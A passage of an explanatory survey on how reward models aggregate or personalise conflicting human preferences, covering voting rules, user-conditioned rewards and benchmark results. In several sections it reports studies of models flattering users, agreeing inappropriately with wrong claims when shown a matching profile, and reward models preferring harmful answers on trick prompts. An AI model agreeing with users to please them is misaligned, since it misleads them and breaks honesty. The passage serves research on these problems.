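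A designer can also use the predicted distribution of scores to choose a cautious compromise. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of a distributional model's predicted scores reduced this to 13%. On harmless prompts, this method picked the more helpful answer 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model. It suits a designer who wants to avoid answers that some people find terrible, but it can't identify which user wants which answer.

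### Choosing another voting rule

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses as implicit voting rules, so changing the training changes the rule. Developers commonly do this when they replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many alternatives an answer beats, and blue wins the colour example with two victories to red's one.

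Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour the **maximal lottery**, a probability distribution over the answers that no other distribution beats on average. In this example, it always chooses blue. If majorities preferred red to blue, blue to green and green to red by equal margins, it would choose each colour a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback approximates this rule by training the policy against competing policies, without reducing people's choices to one score per answer.

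*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes that the policy instead represent groups in proportion to their size. For the five people, that would mean answering blue 60% of the time and red 40%. If each person gets one answer, an average of 52% would get their favourite, compared with 60% if everyone got blue. Changing the rule changes who misses out, but a policy that can't distinguish the two camps can't give everyone their favourite.

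### Telling the model whose preferences apply

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) argue for conditioning on the user, using the example of a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy, while a policy that learns who is asking before it answers can satisfy everyone. The difference of 0.49 in the fraction of users satisfied is the information gap described earlier, with users as the goals.

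The reward model scores an answer as a weighted sum of features, r_h(x,y) = w_h · φ(x,y). It learns the features φ from all raters' choices, so the data must include an anonymous code for each rater. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights w_h from a few of that user's choices. The policy can also take these weights as an input, like the reward-conditioned agents described earlier.

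If only the reward model received the weights, the policy would still settle on a compromise, as with the critic and actor earlier. Developers can avoid retraining the language model by generating several answers and using the personal reward model to pick one.

The number of choices collected from each person also matters. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one choice per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Two choices per person can distinguish them under mild conditions, because they show which preferences occur together in the same person. Kwon and colleagues used pairs of rewards from one episode for the same reason.

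Developers can also state a principle instead of identifying a user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) show in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that such principles need careful wording. They trained a small language model with scores from an AI judge that followed written criteria for values such as empathy or supportiveness. They selected 20 values likely to encourage flattery. For instance, the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained to emphasise these values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them.

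### Shared and personal reward models compared

Conditioning helps when people disagree in ways the model can learn. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, created 60 artificial users with different tastes. On choices not used in training, a shared reward model was right 52% of the time and a personal one 91%.

The same method showed no benefit from personalising on real people's choices. Eldagla and colleagues gave each user a shared set of weights plus a personal adjustment, then removed the adjustments to measure their effect. On the Community Alignment dataset, where the users they studied had a median of 225 choices each, the adjustments changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points (standard deviation 0.19). For new users with five recorded choices, personalising reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. On PRISM, a dataset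 of people from 75 countries, the benefit was also about zero.

PRISM has far fewer choices per person, but that alone does not explain the result, because the method detected an artificial disagreement that the researchers added to the data. The real differences between users may be small compared with what they share, or the reward model's features may not capture those differences.

They also found a formatting error in the released code for LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. The code stored rejected answers in a different format from chosen ones, so a model could tell them apart without learning any preferences. Correcting this reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

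Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Personalized RewardBench*. They used an AI model to write one answer that met a user's stated needs and another that ignored them. The table shows how often each reward model scored the first answer higher. The shared model and the two personalised methods, VPL and GPO, all started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model.

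| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley–Terry | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| GPO | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |

Personalising raised scores by 6 to 10 points in two subjects and made no gain in the third. A third method, PAL, did about as well as guessing. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model, scored 72% to 76% without any user profile. Much of the difference between the answers therefore did not depend on the user. Human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general.

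Some apparent disagreement is only a difference in how people use a rating scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) kept a shared reward model but fitted a separate line for each PRISM user to convert the model's scores into that user's ratings. This cut the typical error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. Accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred stayed at 68.3%, because changing the scale doesn't change the order of the answers.

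### When a shared answer is better

Conditioning depends on reliable information about the user. Suppose a system guesses which colour camp each person belongs to and is right 60% of the time in both camps. It gives 60% of people their favourite, the same share as choosing blue for everyone. But red supporters get their favourite 60% of the time instead of never, while the rate for blue supporters drops from 100% to 60%. Conditioning can help a minority even when the average doesn't improve, and a designer will see this only by scoring each group separately.

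Demographics are a poor substitute for information about the individual. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained how people used the rating scale. Only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in one of the two fitted values. When a system knows little about a user, it should stay close to the shared model. Barreto and colleagues add that a shared model is often better when users mostly agree, because it needs less data.

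Privacy is another reason to prefer a compromise, since a detailed profile can reveal far more than the current question requires. But conditioning doesn't always need a stored profile. A user can ask for a short answer in the prompt, and the system can delete the request afterwards.

A shared policy is also more consistent. Two employees who ask about the same safety rule should get the same rule, even if one wants more explanation. Developers can condition the style and level of detail on what each user wants while keeping the substance fixed. But giving everyone the same answer can be unfair, because, as the Pell Grant example shows, a shared policy can fail the people who most need help. If the chatbot cannot ask about income, mentioning the grant to everyone is a better compromise than following the vote.

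The most serious objection is that a personalised model may tell people what they like to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on claims that called for correction or qualification. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. Another person's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match with the user.

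Some models often agreed inappropriately even without the profile. People's choices in training data can contribute to this, but only weakly. In one of the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate.

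The effect of a profile also depends on the model's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models and found that personal information generally made them more emotionally supportive. It also made them more likely to challenge the user's framing of a problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates. A developer can therefore let the profile influence tone and relevant personal advice, but withhold it when the model has to judge whether a claim is true.
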